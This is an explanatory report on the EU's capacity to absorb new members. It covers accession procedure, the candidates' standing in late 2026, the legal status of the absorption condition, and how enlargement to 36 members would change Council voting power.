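# The EU's absorption capacity and internal reform before enlargement

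## How the EU decides and how a state joins it

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 European states that make many of their laws together and pay into a common budget. It began with six members and has grown through seven rounds of enlargement. Ten more states are waiting to join. Some have nearly finished their membership talks, while others have held few or none.

Absorption capacity is the EU's ability to take in new members and still function and develop. EU leaders named it as a consideration in 1993, when they also set out what applicants had to achieve. Governments have disagreed ever since about how much it requires of existing members. That disagreement is hard to understand without knowing who takes decisions in the EU and how often one government can hold up an applicant.

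### Who decides, and by what vote

The European Council brings together the member states' heads of state or government, under its own president, to set the Union's overall direction. It decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise. The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", is a separate body in which ministers from each government adopt laws and take most of the decisions on accession. The European Commission is the executive. It alone proposes EU laws, and it also enforces them, examines the candidates and reports on them every autumn. EU citizens directly elect the European Parliament every five years, and Parliament shares with the Council the power to adopt and amend laws.

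Ministers in the Council vote under one of two main rules. Under unanimity, a single member state can block a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Under qualified-majority voting (QMV), a decision needs the support of a large majority of states that together represent a large majority of the EU's population, so no government can block it alone. QMV is the usual rule for legislation. Unanimity still applies where governments have been least willing to be outvoted, for example on foreign policy, taxation and the long-term budget. Almost every step in admitting a new member also requires unanimity.

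### The steps to membership

Any European state that respects the Union's values, including democracy and the rule of law, may apply under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union. To join, it must meet the Copenhagen criteria, which EU leaders set in June 1993. It needs a market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU, and stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, which include adopting the *acquis*, the body of EU law.

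The order of events, as the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union* and the European Commission's *Steps towards joining* describe it, is this:

1. The state applies to the Council, which asks the Commission for an opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the European Council may declare the state a candidate. Every member must agree.
2. On the Commission's recommendation, the Council decides whether to open negotiations, and on what framework. Every member must agree.
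3. The Commission goes through the acquis with the candidate, one policy field at a time, to see how well prepared it is ("screening"). The Council then decides which fields to open for negotiation, sometimes only after the candidate has met conditions called opening benchmarks. Every member must agree, each time.
4. The candidate changes its laws and shows that it can apply them. Once it has met the closing benchmarks in a field, the Council provisionally closes that field. Every member must agree, again each time.
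5. The two sides write the terms into an accession treaty, including the financial arrangements, any transition periods and any safeguard clauses. Parliament must consent and the Council must approve before anyone signs. Every member must agree.
6. The newcomer and each existing member ratify the treaty under their own constitutions, by a parliamentary vote or a referendum. Every member must ratify, so national parliaments, and in some countries voters, can now stop the accession too.

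The policy fields in steps 3 and 4 are called "chapters". The current talks cover 33 chapters, which the EU now groups into six "clusters". The first cluster, called "fundamentals", includes the courts and basic rights. It opens first and closes last, so a candidate that stalls on judicial reform holds up its entire negotiation.

Accession talks are negotiations only in a limited sense, because the candidate has to adopt rules that others wrote. The bargaining is mostly about when it adopts them and with what help. The EU can reopen a closed chapter until the two sides have agreed on everything, which is why officials always call such chapters "provisionally" closed.

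Joining the EU takes more than forty decisions that any one of 27 governments can block, even before ratification begins. They cover opening six clusters, closing 33 chapters, granting candidate status, starting talks and agreeing the treaty. Ministers often take several decisions in one sitting, so there are fewer meetings at which a government might use its veto. But one determined government can still stall the process, as Ukraine and Moldova found. EU leaders agreed in December 2023 to open talks with both, but the talks began only on 15 June 2026, after Hungarian voters elected a new government and so removed the last obstacle, as Jozwiak reported in *With EU Door Finally Open, Ukraine And Moldova Look To Race*. In October the 27 ambassadors cleared the way for two more clusters only once Hungary dropped its reluctance about Ukraine, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova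 are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026).

Ratification is slow even when nobody objects. The Brussels Times, in *EU Enlargement*, estimates that it takes one to two years. In the meantime the joining state is an "acceding country", whose representatives may speak in EU bodies but not vote.

### From six members to 28, and back to 27

| Year | Change | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany found the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU | 6 |
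| 1973 | Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom join | 9 |
| 1981 | Greece joins | 10 |
| 1986 | Portugal and Spain join | 12 |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland and Sweden join | 15 |
| 2004 | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia join | 25 |
| 2007 | Bulgaria and Romania join | 27 |
| 2013 | Croatia joins | 28 |
| 2020 | The United Kingdom leaves | 27 |

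The 2004 enlargement was the only one to bring in more than three states. Bulgaria and Romania belonged to the same wave but reformed too slowly to join that year. No state has joined since Croatia more than thirteen years ago, the longest gap since 1973.

### Who is waiting in December 2026

The Commission published its yearly assessment of the candidates, the enlargement package, on 4 November 2026. It proposed one-year "indicative roadmaps" for four states whose talks had moved "at an unprecedented pace": Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) summarises its findings on all ten.

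Montenegro is the closest to joining, having provisionally closed 25 of its 33 negotiating chapters by 19 November, when the EU closed those on taxation and regional policy, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The country aims to close the rest by the end of the year. Thomas Byrne, European affairs minister of Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, called that aim realistic. The Commission says work on the accession treaty is already "well underway", and it has presented a financial package to go with the treaty.

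Montenegro's timetable is in some doubt. The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) puts the country slightly behind the Commission's schedule, with ten chapters left rather than eight. The extra two are probably chapters 34 and 35, on institutions and leftover issues, which the count of 33 omits. Euronews (2026) attributed the delay to bilateral disputes, which any single member can bring into the accession talks because of the unanimity rule. Even if Montenegro finishes in December, the treaty must still be signed and then ratified by all 27 members, so entry before 2028 would be quick.

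Albania has opened all its negotiating clusters. The Commission found that it had met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, which makes it possible to close four chapters. The Commission also noted the largest protests in Albania since the end of one-party rule, which Euronews described as slowing the country's progress.

Moldova and Ukraine have moved quickly since June. By mid-October each had opened four clusters, which contain 24 of the 33 chapters under the count in The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). The Commission considers that both countries have met the conditions for opening the other two clusters, which cover some of the most expensive subjects, including agriculture and regional funding. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reported that Ukraine hoped to open them at a ministers' meeting on 15 December, before elections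 in several member states made the decision harder.

Opening a chapter only starts the work on it, and the dates for finishing the talks are much less certain. Moldova wants to close its talks by early 2028, a goal the Commission has called ambitious but achievable. According to h.ua, the Commission has been considering 2028 for Moldova and 2029 for Ukraine, but an EU official would not confirm any date. If 2029 is about right and ratification takes its usual year or two, Ukraine would join in 2030 or 2031.

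The other six are a long way behind:

- Serbia has been negotiating for more than a decade and made no substantive progress in the past year. Its politics have just changed, however. A student-led list won the October 2026 election, and its government may put EU accession to a referendum, according to headlines in The New Union Post's coverage around *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).
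- North Macedonia formally began talks in 2022 but has yet to open a cluster. It has not adopted the constitutional amendments it promised, after a long dispute with Bulgaria over identity, language and history.
- Bosnia and Herzegovina got the leaders' agreement to open talks in March 2024. The Commission now describes it as "increasingly disengaging" from the EU path.
- Kosovo applied in December 2022 and is not yet a candidate. A long institutional crisis stalled its reforms, though it has eased.
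- Türkiye applied in 1987 and began negotiating in 2005. The talks have stood still since 2018, and the Commission reports growing legal pressure on elected officials and the opposition.
- Georgia is "a candidate country in name only", in the Commission's phrase. Its government decided in November 2024 not to pursue the opening of talks.

Iceland might have become an eleventh country seeking EU membership. It applied in 2009 and froze its talks in 2013. In August 2026, its voters rejected resuming them by 52.8% to 47.2% (The Brussels Times, *Iceland votes against EU membership talks*, 2026).

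### Widening and deepening

In EU debates, "widening" means admitting new members, and "deepening" means closer integration among existing members, for instance by making more decisions jointly or giving up national vetoes. The EU has tended to discuss the two together. Successive enlargements took up a substantial part of the negotiations that led to the Treaty of Lisbon, which has set the EU's basic rules since 2009. Some of the treaty's changes were meant to last, so that the EU would not need new amendments each time a state joined.

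On that view, the EU has already done much, if not all, of its preparation. The European Parliament evidently disagreed in February 2024, when it adopted a resolution on deepening integration "in view of future enlargement". The urgency of reform depends a good deal on which states join. Montenegro has little more than 600,000 people, and the EU could probably absorb it alone without difficulty. Ukraine would be one of the largest members, and several other states are also waiting to join. Each new member would gain a say in EU decisions and a veto wherever unanimity applies. The existing members therefore have to decide what the EU must change before others join.

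## What the absorption condition says and whether it binds

EU leaders worded the absorption condition much more loosely than the Copenhagen criteria, and lawyers and governments have argued about whether it is a condition at all.

### One sentence beside the criteria

At the Copenhagen summit, the European Council (1993) promised membership to the countries of Central and Eastern Europe that had association agreements with the Community and wanted to join. Accession would follow "as soon as" a country met the political and economic conditions, which the leaders wrote that membership "requires" or "presupposes". In the next sentence, they described the Union's "capacity to absorb new members, while maintaining the momentum of European integration" as "an important consideration" in the interest of both the Union and the candidates.

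The Union's capacity is a consideration that others can outweigh, whereas candidates have to meet the requirements set for them. The leaders did not specify how to measure that capacity, who would judge it, or what would happen if it fell short. They promised to "follow closely" the progress of each associated country, but not the Union's own. Taken literally, their promise to admit a country "as soon as" it was ready left no room for delay on the Union's account, which is not entirely consistent with making the Union's capacity a consideration.

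The Commission had already raised this worry in its 1976 opinion on Greece's application, when it wanted any new enlargement to come with a "substantial improvement" in the efficiency of decision-making (Hassin 2007, *The EU's Integration Capacity*). Greece joined in 1981, five years before the Single European Act, the first comprehensive reform of the Community.

After 1993 the leaders' language became firmer. At Luxembourg in December 1997 they declared, as *The Power of the Copenhagen Criteria* (Marktler 2006) quotes, that each applicant's accession would depend on the Copenhagen criteria and on "the Union's ability to assimilate new members". In December 2005 they made what is now North Macedonia a candidate and again said that its next steps would depend partly on absorption capacity.

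### The dispute over one word in June 2006

In June 2005, shortly after French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, French president Jacques Chirac called for a debate on enlargement and the Union's borders. A year later Austria, which then chaired the European Council, circulated draft conclusions that called absorption capacity a "criterion". France in particular hoped to rank it equally with the political and economic criteria, according to Agence Europe's *Final text no longer describes EU absorption capacity as accession “criterion”* (2006).

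More than half of the leaders objected, including those of the United Kingdom, Sweden, Italy and the newest member states. European Sources Online's *Marking out the limits of Europe* (2006) recounts that the word was still in the draft on the second morning of the summit, but the leaders took it out of the final text. They agreed instead that the Union must be "able to function politically, financially and institutionally as it enlarges".

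The objectors had a practical reason to oppose calling absorption capacity a criterion. A candidate can reform its courts, but it cannot change the voting rules in the Council or the size of the EU budget. If absorption capacity became a criterion, a country could meet every demand made of it and still fail a test that the existing members both defined and judged. Riccardi, in *European Council says EU “absorption capacity” is not a criterion*, wrote that some people saw the idea as "a covert way of closing the door". Later that year, a report by the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, argued that the concept could become "a dangerous tool", according to the Centre for European Reform (2006), a think tank.

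Türkiye had begun its accession talks eight months before the summit and had the most to lose of any candidate. Riccardi did not think France was trying to obstruct it, and offered a more innocent reading of the new formula. In this reading, "financially" covered the Union's ability to keep paying for its farm and regional policies, which it could not afford to extend to Türkiye under the existing rules. "Institutionally" could refer to Türkiye's size, since under the proposed constitution it would have had more weight than any other member in both the Council and Parliament.

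The effect of the deletion is unclear because Wolfgang Schüssel, the Austrian chancellor who had chaired the meeting, described the result in two ways. In Agence Europe's report, he told the press that absorption capacity "is part of the accession criteria" and "a condition for accession". European Sources Online reports that he admitted the leaders had dropped the idea of a criterion and kept a condition, "which is a separate and independent point". The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, assured the candidates that there were "no new membership criteria", and Chirac agreed that nothing had become tougher. Riccardi concluded that "criterion" and "condition" meant the same thing, and that the change did no harm if everyone was happy.

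### The Commission's definition

Schüssel wanted "a definition and an objective assessment" instead of vague phrases, and the leaders had asked the Commission for a report. The report appeared in November 2006 as an annex to the European Commission's *Enlargement Strategy and Main Challenges 2006* (2006). The Commission now preferred the term "integration capacity". "Absorption capacity" had first meant, according to Hassin, the amount of foreign capital a country could use, and EU officials had mostly invoked it to cap subsidies to candidates at 4% of their GDP. Schüssel also disliked the old term because he thought the EU wants to welcome countries, not absorb them.

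On the European Commission's definition, the Union has integration capacity if it can admit countries at a particular time and still pursue the objectives of its treaties. The Commission called this "first and foremost a functional concept". The question was whether an enlarged Union would still work, and the Commission dealt separately with the argument about where Europe ends. It divided the Union's side of the matter into three components:

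- Institutions have to go on taking decisions effectively. The Treaty of Nice, then in force, provided for up to 27 members, and Bulgaria and Romania were about to take the last two places. Before admitting anyone else, the members would have to agree on seats in Parliament and votes in the Council. The Commission wanted a "new institutional settlement" by the time the next candidate was likely to be ready.
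- Common policies have to go on meeting their goals. The Commission promised to assess how each accession would affect fields such as farming, regional funding, transport, border management and the movement of people. Governments could use the results to ask for transition periods or other special arrangements in the negotiations.
- The budget has to pay for those policies sustainably. Every opinion on an application would include an estimate of the cost, and the EU would have to settle the overall sum before any further accession.

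The Commission treated public support as essential, though not as a fourth component. It wrote that citizens "need to be ready for further enlargement" and would be more willing to support it if they were confident that the Union could cope. It left persuading them mainly to national governments.

The Commission thus committed itself to a series of assessments, but its report did not say what finding would show that the Union was not ready. In the main strategy paper, the Commission named two factors that determine integration capacity, and the second was the readiness of the candidates. On that definition, the Union's capacity rises when an applicant reforms its courts, even if the Union has changed nothing. Hassin noticed the shift from the capacity *of* the EU to take in members to the capacity of candidates to integrate *into* it, and regretted that the members had so far sidestepped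 institutional reform.

Members of the European Parliament were also dissatisfied. In their resolution on *Enlargement Strategy and Main Challenges 2006–2007* (2006), they called the special report "an unsatisfactory answer" to their request and its treatment of institutions superficial. They insisted that integration capacity was a prerequisite for successful enlargement that the Union was responsible for improving, not a new criterion for candidates. They also warned against confusing it with public perceptions of enlargement. Less than two years later, Parliament gave the concept four elements, including a communication strategy to inform public opinion, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. In April 2008, fifteen years after Copenhagen, Agence Europe's *Elmar Brok wants tougher 'EU integration capacity' criterion* (2008) still reported that nobody had defined the condition in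 detail.

Leaders broadly accepted the Commission's approach in December 2006, but according to Hassin they did not take up the demand for institutional reform before the next accession. The Treaty of Lisbon nevertheless brought institutional reform in 2009, before Croatia joined in 2013. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Reluctant Magnet* (2023), the debate was then dormant until Ukraine and Moldova became candidates in 2022.

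### Can anyone measure it?

Before the Commission reported, Michael Emerson and three co-authors at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, attacked the concept in *Just what is this "absorption capacity" of the European Union?* (Aydın, Noutcheva and colleagues, 2006). They wanted officials either to break the term into parts that they could examine separately or to stop using it in official texts. Their own list went beyond the Commission's and included the labour market, society's capacity to absorb immigration and the Union's ability to assure its strategic security.

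Emerson's main objection, in Telos' *De-constructing the European Union's 'absorptive capacity'*, was that none of these is a fixed quantity. Workers had moved west after 2004, but the resulting labour shortages would push up wages at home and slow the flow. The EU was spending about a third of one percent of GDP on its poorest regions, and countries grow out of that category, as Greece, Portugal and Spain had done. Public opinion on the EU had swung widely over two decades, so nobody could forecast it for 2015 or later, when the next big enlargement might come. Speaking of a single "absorptive capacity" gave the impression of a "pseudo-scientific and static reality", which populist politicians could exploit.

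This is a good objection to the view that the Union is full, but a weaker one to the Commission's definition, which concerns only capacity at a particular time. Some limits are fixed for a time. The long-term budget, for example, runs for seven years, and a country that joins partway through has to fit into it or reopen it.

Emerson's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that the Union's institutional capacity "is going to be what its leaders choose it to be". When those leaders ask the Commission to report on it, the answer depends on decisions they have yet to make themselves. Officials can estimate what Ukraine would cost under present farm policy, but they cannot find out through research whether 27 governments will agree to change that policy.

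Katinka Barysch of the Centre for European Reform argued in *Absorption capacity* that a debate about absorbing new members "only looks at one side of the enlargement balance sheet", because they also bring workers, markets and diplomatic weight.

An economist has since tried to put both sides into one model. Gabrisch (2024), in *The EU’s Capacity for Enlargement*, borrowed it from *The Size of Nations* (2003), in which Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked how large a state can grow before its people differ too much to share one government. Applied to a union of states, it works like this:

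1. Size brings each inhabitant some benefits. A bigger market raises productivity, members share the cost of security, and common rules make cross-border business cheaper. The union can also help a member hit by a disaster.
2. Diversity brings each inhabitant some costs. People in different countries want different things from common policies, so agreement takes more officials, meetings and compromises. Poorer regions need transfers, and a single currency may suit some economies badly.
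3. Imagine first a union in which everyone wants the same things. At this starting point, which Gabrisch labels A, the members enjoy the benefits of size in full.
4. The union now admits countries whose preferences differ. With each enlargement the costs of diversity rise and use up more of the benefits. At point B the two are equal.
5. Any expansion past B puts the union into "overstretch", where diversity costs more than size is worth.
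6. There are two ways back. Reform can make it cheaper to act together, which moves the break-even point further out, to C, and makes room for new members. Otherwise the union can shrink, as it did when the United Kingdom left.

Suppose that size is worth €100 a year to each inhabitant and diversity costs €60, a net gain of €40. An enlargement then raises the figures to €110 and €85. The gain falls to €25, so the old members would have been better off refusing, even though the union is still short of point B. If a reform had cut the cost of diversity to €65, the gain would have been €45 and everyone could have welcomed the newcomers. Point B is therefore an outer limit, beyond which the union is not worth having, and existing members might reasonably want to stop or reform well before they reach it.

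The historical evidence for the model is thin. Gabrisch suggests that the economic stagnation known as "Eurosclerosis" came partly from overstretch after the enlargements of 1973 to 1986, and that the Single European Act cured it by moving the Community from B to C. But the same period saw two oil crises and the collapse of the postwar exchange-rate system, as Gabrisch acknowledges. Spain and Portugal can hardly have contributed, since they joined in 1986 and economists were already writing about Eurosclerosis in 1985. Gabrisch also cites a 700% rise in Community legal acts between 1971 and 2000 as a sign of how many different preferences the members had to reconcile. But the members were building a single market in those years, which would have required a great deal of legislation even without enlargement.

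Gabrisch thinks today's Union has moved closer to B but is unsure whether it has arrived. The main evidence offered is how intensely people were discussing reform in 2023. The article does not try to measure the limit, but it shows that the idea of one is coherent and that the limit depends on how the Union organises itself as well as on who joins. The model also suggests a way to tell honest uses of the condition from pretexts. A government uses it rationally when it objects because of the effect on the Union as a whole, rather than to pursue a purely national quarrel. Gabrisch's examples of such quarrels include Bulgaria's veto of North Macedonia's talks in 2020.

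### What the law requires

The 1993 sentence has a legal basis in the treaties, but a weak one. Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, the conditions of eligibility that the European Council has agreed "shall be taken into account", and lawyers understand this as a reference to the Copenhagen criteria. At most, this requires the member states to take into account the Union's capacity to absorb new members, which their leaders called a consideration. The word "eligibility" also fits the absorption condition poorly, since it normally describes an applicant rather than the Union.

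In *Ascertaining the Nature of the Link between Enlarging and Reforming*, a 2026 article in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, Serhii Lashyn accepts that the condition is part of EU law but explains why it is strange. It depends on the Union alone, but only the candidates suffer if the Union fails to meet it. The Union also decides what the condition means, how to fulfil it and whether it has done so, which goes against the principle that no one should judge their own case. The Union has no benchmarks for its reforms, although candidates have detailed ones for theirs. Lashyn therefore prefers to call the absorption requirement a condition for *enlargement*, rather than one of the conditions for *accession* that a candidate can work on. In practice it can serve as an "emergency brake" on a country that has met every other condition.

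How much reform the condition requires depends partly on what "maintaining the momentum of European integration" means. Lashyn distinguishes deepening from preparing for more members, which only means adjusting institutions and policies to work with a larger number. A government that reads the 1993 sentence as requiring only preparation could be satisfied with fairly modest changes, whereas one that expects continued deepening may never consider the Union ready. Lashyn doubts that even preparation requires treaty change, arguing that the treaties of Amsterdam and Nice were helpful but not necessary for admitting the 2004 entrants, and that making enlargement wait for reform was above all a political decision.

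Lashyn cites a contrary view from the scholar Geoffrey Edwards, who has read the condition as legally obliging the Union to reform its institutions. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this duty. A candidate has no say in the Union's constitutional reforms before it joins, and a court could not order 27 states to ratify an amendment.

The wording of Article 49 also counts against a duty to reform first. A new member needs seats in Parliament and a place in the other institutions, so some treaty adjustments are unavoidable. *Another “Big Bang” enlargement?*, a 2024 editorial in the *Common Market Law Review*, points out that Article 49 provides for making these adjustments in the accession treaty itself. The legally necessary changes can therefore take effect when the state joins. The editorial calls it "debatable" whether enlargement needs far-reaching institutional reform beforehand.

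No judgment of the EU's Court of Justice appears to have made internal reform a precondition for enlargement. Lashyn's account of the absorption condition relies on the treaty, official documents and other scholars, and cites no case on the point. The best-known case on accession conditions, *Mattheus v Doego* (1978), concerned what applicants must satisfy. Marktler reports that the Commission argued a state could join only if it was European and its constitution guaranteed democracy and fundamental rights. The Court declined to fix the conditions in advance and left them to the accession procedure.

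The editorial proposes a different precondition, that the Union's institutions make existing members respect democracy and the rule of law before anyone new is admitted. It argues that more majority voting or fewer commissioners will achieve little while some governments ignore the treaties and the Court's rulings. The Union already has the legal tools to enforce compliance and would not need treaty change. This is a judgment about what would make enlargement work, and the editorial cites no rule that would stop an accession if the members ignored the advice.

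Governments have never needed the absorption condition to block enlargement, because almost every step requires unanimity. The *Another "Big Bang" enlargement?* editorial argues that the law gives them less freedom to do so than they assume. Article 49 requires unanimity only at the start of the procedure and at ratification, and the dozens of vetoes in between are a matter of practice. Once the members have jointly decided to negotiate, their treaty duty of "sincere cooperation" should limit how far any one of them can obstruct the talks. A government that wanted to hold up a chapter would have to show that it was protecting a legitimate interest and had no milder way to do so.

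If the Court adopted that view, a government could no longer stall a candidate halfway through the accession process merely by asserting that the Union was unprepared. The argument does not extend to ratification, however, so a national parliament that thinks the Union is unprepared can still reject the accession treaty without having to prove it.

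## How more members change voting in the Council

When the Commission defined integration capacity in 2006, it put the institutions' ability to keep making decisions first. For the Council, the effect of enlargement on that ability can be partly calculated, because the treaties fix how many votes a decision needs. The effect differs under the two main voting rules. Enlargement mainly shifts influence from some members to others under qualified-majority voting (QMV), whereas each new member gains a veto under unanimity.

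### The qualified-majority rule

A proposal passes by qualified majority when at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. It also passes if fewer than four states vote against it, however many people those states represent, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy together have 47% of the population, but they need a fourth state to block a proposal.

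Opponents can therefore stop a proposal by gathering either more than 45% of the states or at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Ehin (2025) notes in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* that an abstention counts as a vote against, unlike under unanimity. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign-policy chief, the share of states needed to pass it rises from 55% to 72%.

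The Council uses QMV for about 80% of its legislative work, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*. Unanimity still applies to:

- foreign and security policy, including sanctions;
- most decisions on taxation;
- the multiannual financial framework (MFF), which is the EU's long-term budget;
- the admission of new members;
- changes to the treaties, which every member must also ratify.

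### From 27 members to 36

Studies of a larger Council often use a scenario of 36 members, which adds nine countries to the current 27: the six Western Balkan applicants (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia), Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. They leave out Türkiye, whose talks are frozen. Georgia's government has since turned away from membership, so the scenario illustrates a large enlargement and is not a forecast.

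A proposal needs the support of 55% of member states, rounded up to a whole number. With 27 members, 55% is 14.85, so a proposal needs 15 states and 13 can block it. With 36 members, 55% is 19.8, so a proposal would need 20 states and 17 could block it.

| Members | Newcomers | States needed to pass | States needed to block by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | None | 15 | 13 |
| 28 | Montenegro | 16 | 13 |
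| 33 | Six Western Balkan states | 19 | 15 |
| 36 | Those six, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia | 20 | 17 |

Rounding makes the rule slightly stricter at some sizes than at others. A Union of 33 would need 58% of its members to agree, while a Union of 27 or 36 needs just under 56%.

The population condition changes more, almost entirely because of Ukraine. The shares below come from *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), which uses 2023 Eurostat figures for present members and 2022 figures for Ukraine.

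| Country | Share of population, 27 members | Share of population, 36 members |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| France | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Italy | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Spain | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | – | 8.0% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 7.2% |

The five largest members now have 66% of the population, just enough to meet the 65% condition on their own. In a Union of 36 they would have less than 58% and would need Ukraine or several smaller countries. Blocking would also become harder for these large members. France and Germany together have 34.0% of the population today, so they can block with two countries as small as Croatia and Lithuania. With 36 members they would have 29.7% and would need partners closer in size to Belgium and the Netherlands.

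Ukraine's population figure, about 41 million, is the least certain because it dates from just before Russia's full-scale invasion, and millions of people have left since. If the country had 30 million people when it joined, its share would be about 6%, and Poland's would still be larger.

Counting states instead of people gives a different set of winners. Ehin finds that the 13 members that joined between 2004 and 2013 are just enough states to block a proposal today, but would be too few in a Union of 30 (with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia), 33 or 36. The post-communist countries as a whole would gain the ability to block. Their number would rise from 11 now to 20 in a Union of 36, exactly the number of states needed to pass a proposal. The six founding members would still have enough people to block, but would need 14 partners instead of nine to pass a proposal.

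Countries with fewer than 10 million people would make up 23 of the 36 members but only about 17% of the population. If they all agreed, they could block any proposal but could not pass one on their own. Ehin describes formal voting weights and does not predict that any of these groups would vote together. The small countries are unlikely to all agree often. Even the four Visegrád countries (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia), which once presented themselves as a bloc, split over how to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

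### Measuring voting power

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the Council of 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, or 6% of the total. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries' votes in favour came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

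Researchers use power indices to detect such cases. To calculate the Banzhaf index:

1. List every possible group of members that might vote in favour. With 27 members there are about 134 million.
2. Keep the groups that are large enough to pass a proposal.
3. In each of those, find the members that are "critical", meaning that the proposal would fail if that member alone changed sides.
4. Count how often each member is critical, and divide by the total for all members.

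Under the Shapley–Shubik index, members instead join the "yes" side one at a time, in random order, until the proposal reaches the threshold. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its vote brings the proposal to the threshold.

Kovács and colleagues calculated both under the present rules:

| Country | Banzhaf, 27 members | Banzhaf, 36 members | Shapley–Shubik, 27 members | Shapley–Shubik, 36 members |
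|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.2% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| France | 10.1% | 8.3% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| Italy | 8.8% | 7.2% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Spain | 7.7% | 6.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Ukraine | – | 5.4% | – | 6.8% |
| Poland | 6.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

Germany would lose about a sixth of its voting power on the Banzhaf index, and Ukraine would enter as the fifth most powerful member. Every current member would lose some voting power in a Union of 36.

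If only the six Western Balkan countries joined, making a Union of 33, the smallest members would gain voting power, an effect theorists call the paradox of new members. The six would add only about 4% to the population but raise the number of states needed for a qualified majority from 15 to 19, so large members would need more small partners. Malta's Banzhaf index is now 1.74%. Montenegro, which has almost the same share of the population, would have 1.80% in a Union of 33 but only 1.41% in a Union of 36. On this measure, small members have a self-interested reason to welcome the Western Balkans and to hesitate over Ukraine.

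These figures call for some caution because the indices don't reflect alliances or shared interests between countries, and they sometimes give conflicting results. For example, if France and Germany always voted together, their joint Banzhaf index would fall from 18.4% to 14.0% in a Union of 33, then rise to 14.6% in a Union of 36. Their joint Shapley–Shubik index would fall both times, from 41.1% to 37.0% and then to 33.3%.

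The published indices are shares that add up to 100%, so they show who gains and who loses but not whether the Council as a whole finds it harder to decide, which is the bigger problem for absorption capacity. Kovács and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Mylona, which found that admitting the Western Balkan countries would make the Council much less efficient under the voting rules of the time, but not under the double majority that has since replaced them. Ehin cites research finding that the Council's capacity to act improved significantly when the United Kingdom left. Part of that gain probably came from rounding, since the Council needed 16 states out of 28 before Brexit and 15 out of 27 after it. Montenegro's entry would return the requirement to 16 out of 28.

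### Unanimity with 36 vetoes

A simple model shows why unanimity is the bigger worry. Suppose each member blocks a proposal with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The probability that none of the *n* members blocks it is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Chance that each state blocks | Chance of passing, 27 members | Chance of passing, 36 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 70% |
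| 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% |

If each member state has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, expanding from 27 to 36 members would cut the number of proposals that pass under unanimity by more than a third. Under qualified majority voting (QMV), with the same chance of objection, a proposal would fail well under 1% of the time with either 27 or 36 members.

The model is wrong if taken literally, though. Montenegro has provisionally closed 25 negotiating chapters, each of which needed every member's agreement. If each decision had a 25% chance of passing, the chance of closing all 25 would be about one in a million billion. The chance that any one government objects on routine matters must therefore be far below 5%.

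The model also assumes that vetoes are independent, so one state's decision to block doesn't affect another's, and an objection today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. This is unrealistic because governments negotiate until a proposal is acceptable, and a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet if it knows another will block it. Most importantly, vetoes are concentrated among particular governments and on particular subjects.

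Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, is the obvious example. In 2022 it held up a minimum corporate tax and an €18 billion loan to Ukraine. It dropped both objections that December in a deal that also reduced how much of Hungary's EU funding the other governments froze. Duff (2026), in *Unlocking enlargement and building common defence*, describes how Orbán's government later refused to let Ukraine's accession talks begin, which also held up Moldova, and challenged an agreement to give Ukraine another €90 billion. Duff also recalls that the other leaders once moved Ukraine's application forward while Orbán was out of the room. That worked because an absent leader, like one who abstains, does not cast a veto.

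A small change to the model captures this better. Suppose one government blocks half of all proposals and the other 26 block 1% each. A proposal then passes 39% of the time. Adding nine members who also block 1% each would reduce that to 35%, while if the persistent objector became like everyone else, without enlargement, it would rise to 76%. In this version, the danger from enlargement depends less on the number of new members than on the chance that one of them becomes a habitual blocker, though that chance grows with each admission. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The impact of Ukrainian membership on the EU's institutions* similarly judges that Ukraine's veto would not in itself cripple the Union, but that the risk of complications increases as more countries join.

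The Hungarian election of April 2026 came close to testing this. Péter Magyar replaced Orbán, and by early June the new government had dropped the veto on starting Ukraine's talks (Schwartz 2026, *Hungary drops veto of Ukraine's EU membership*). Its agreement was conditional. Jarábik (2026), in *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*, describes a compromise in which Hungary secured recognition of its concerns about the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority.

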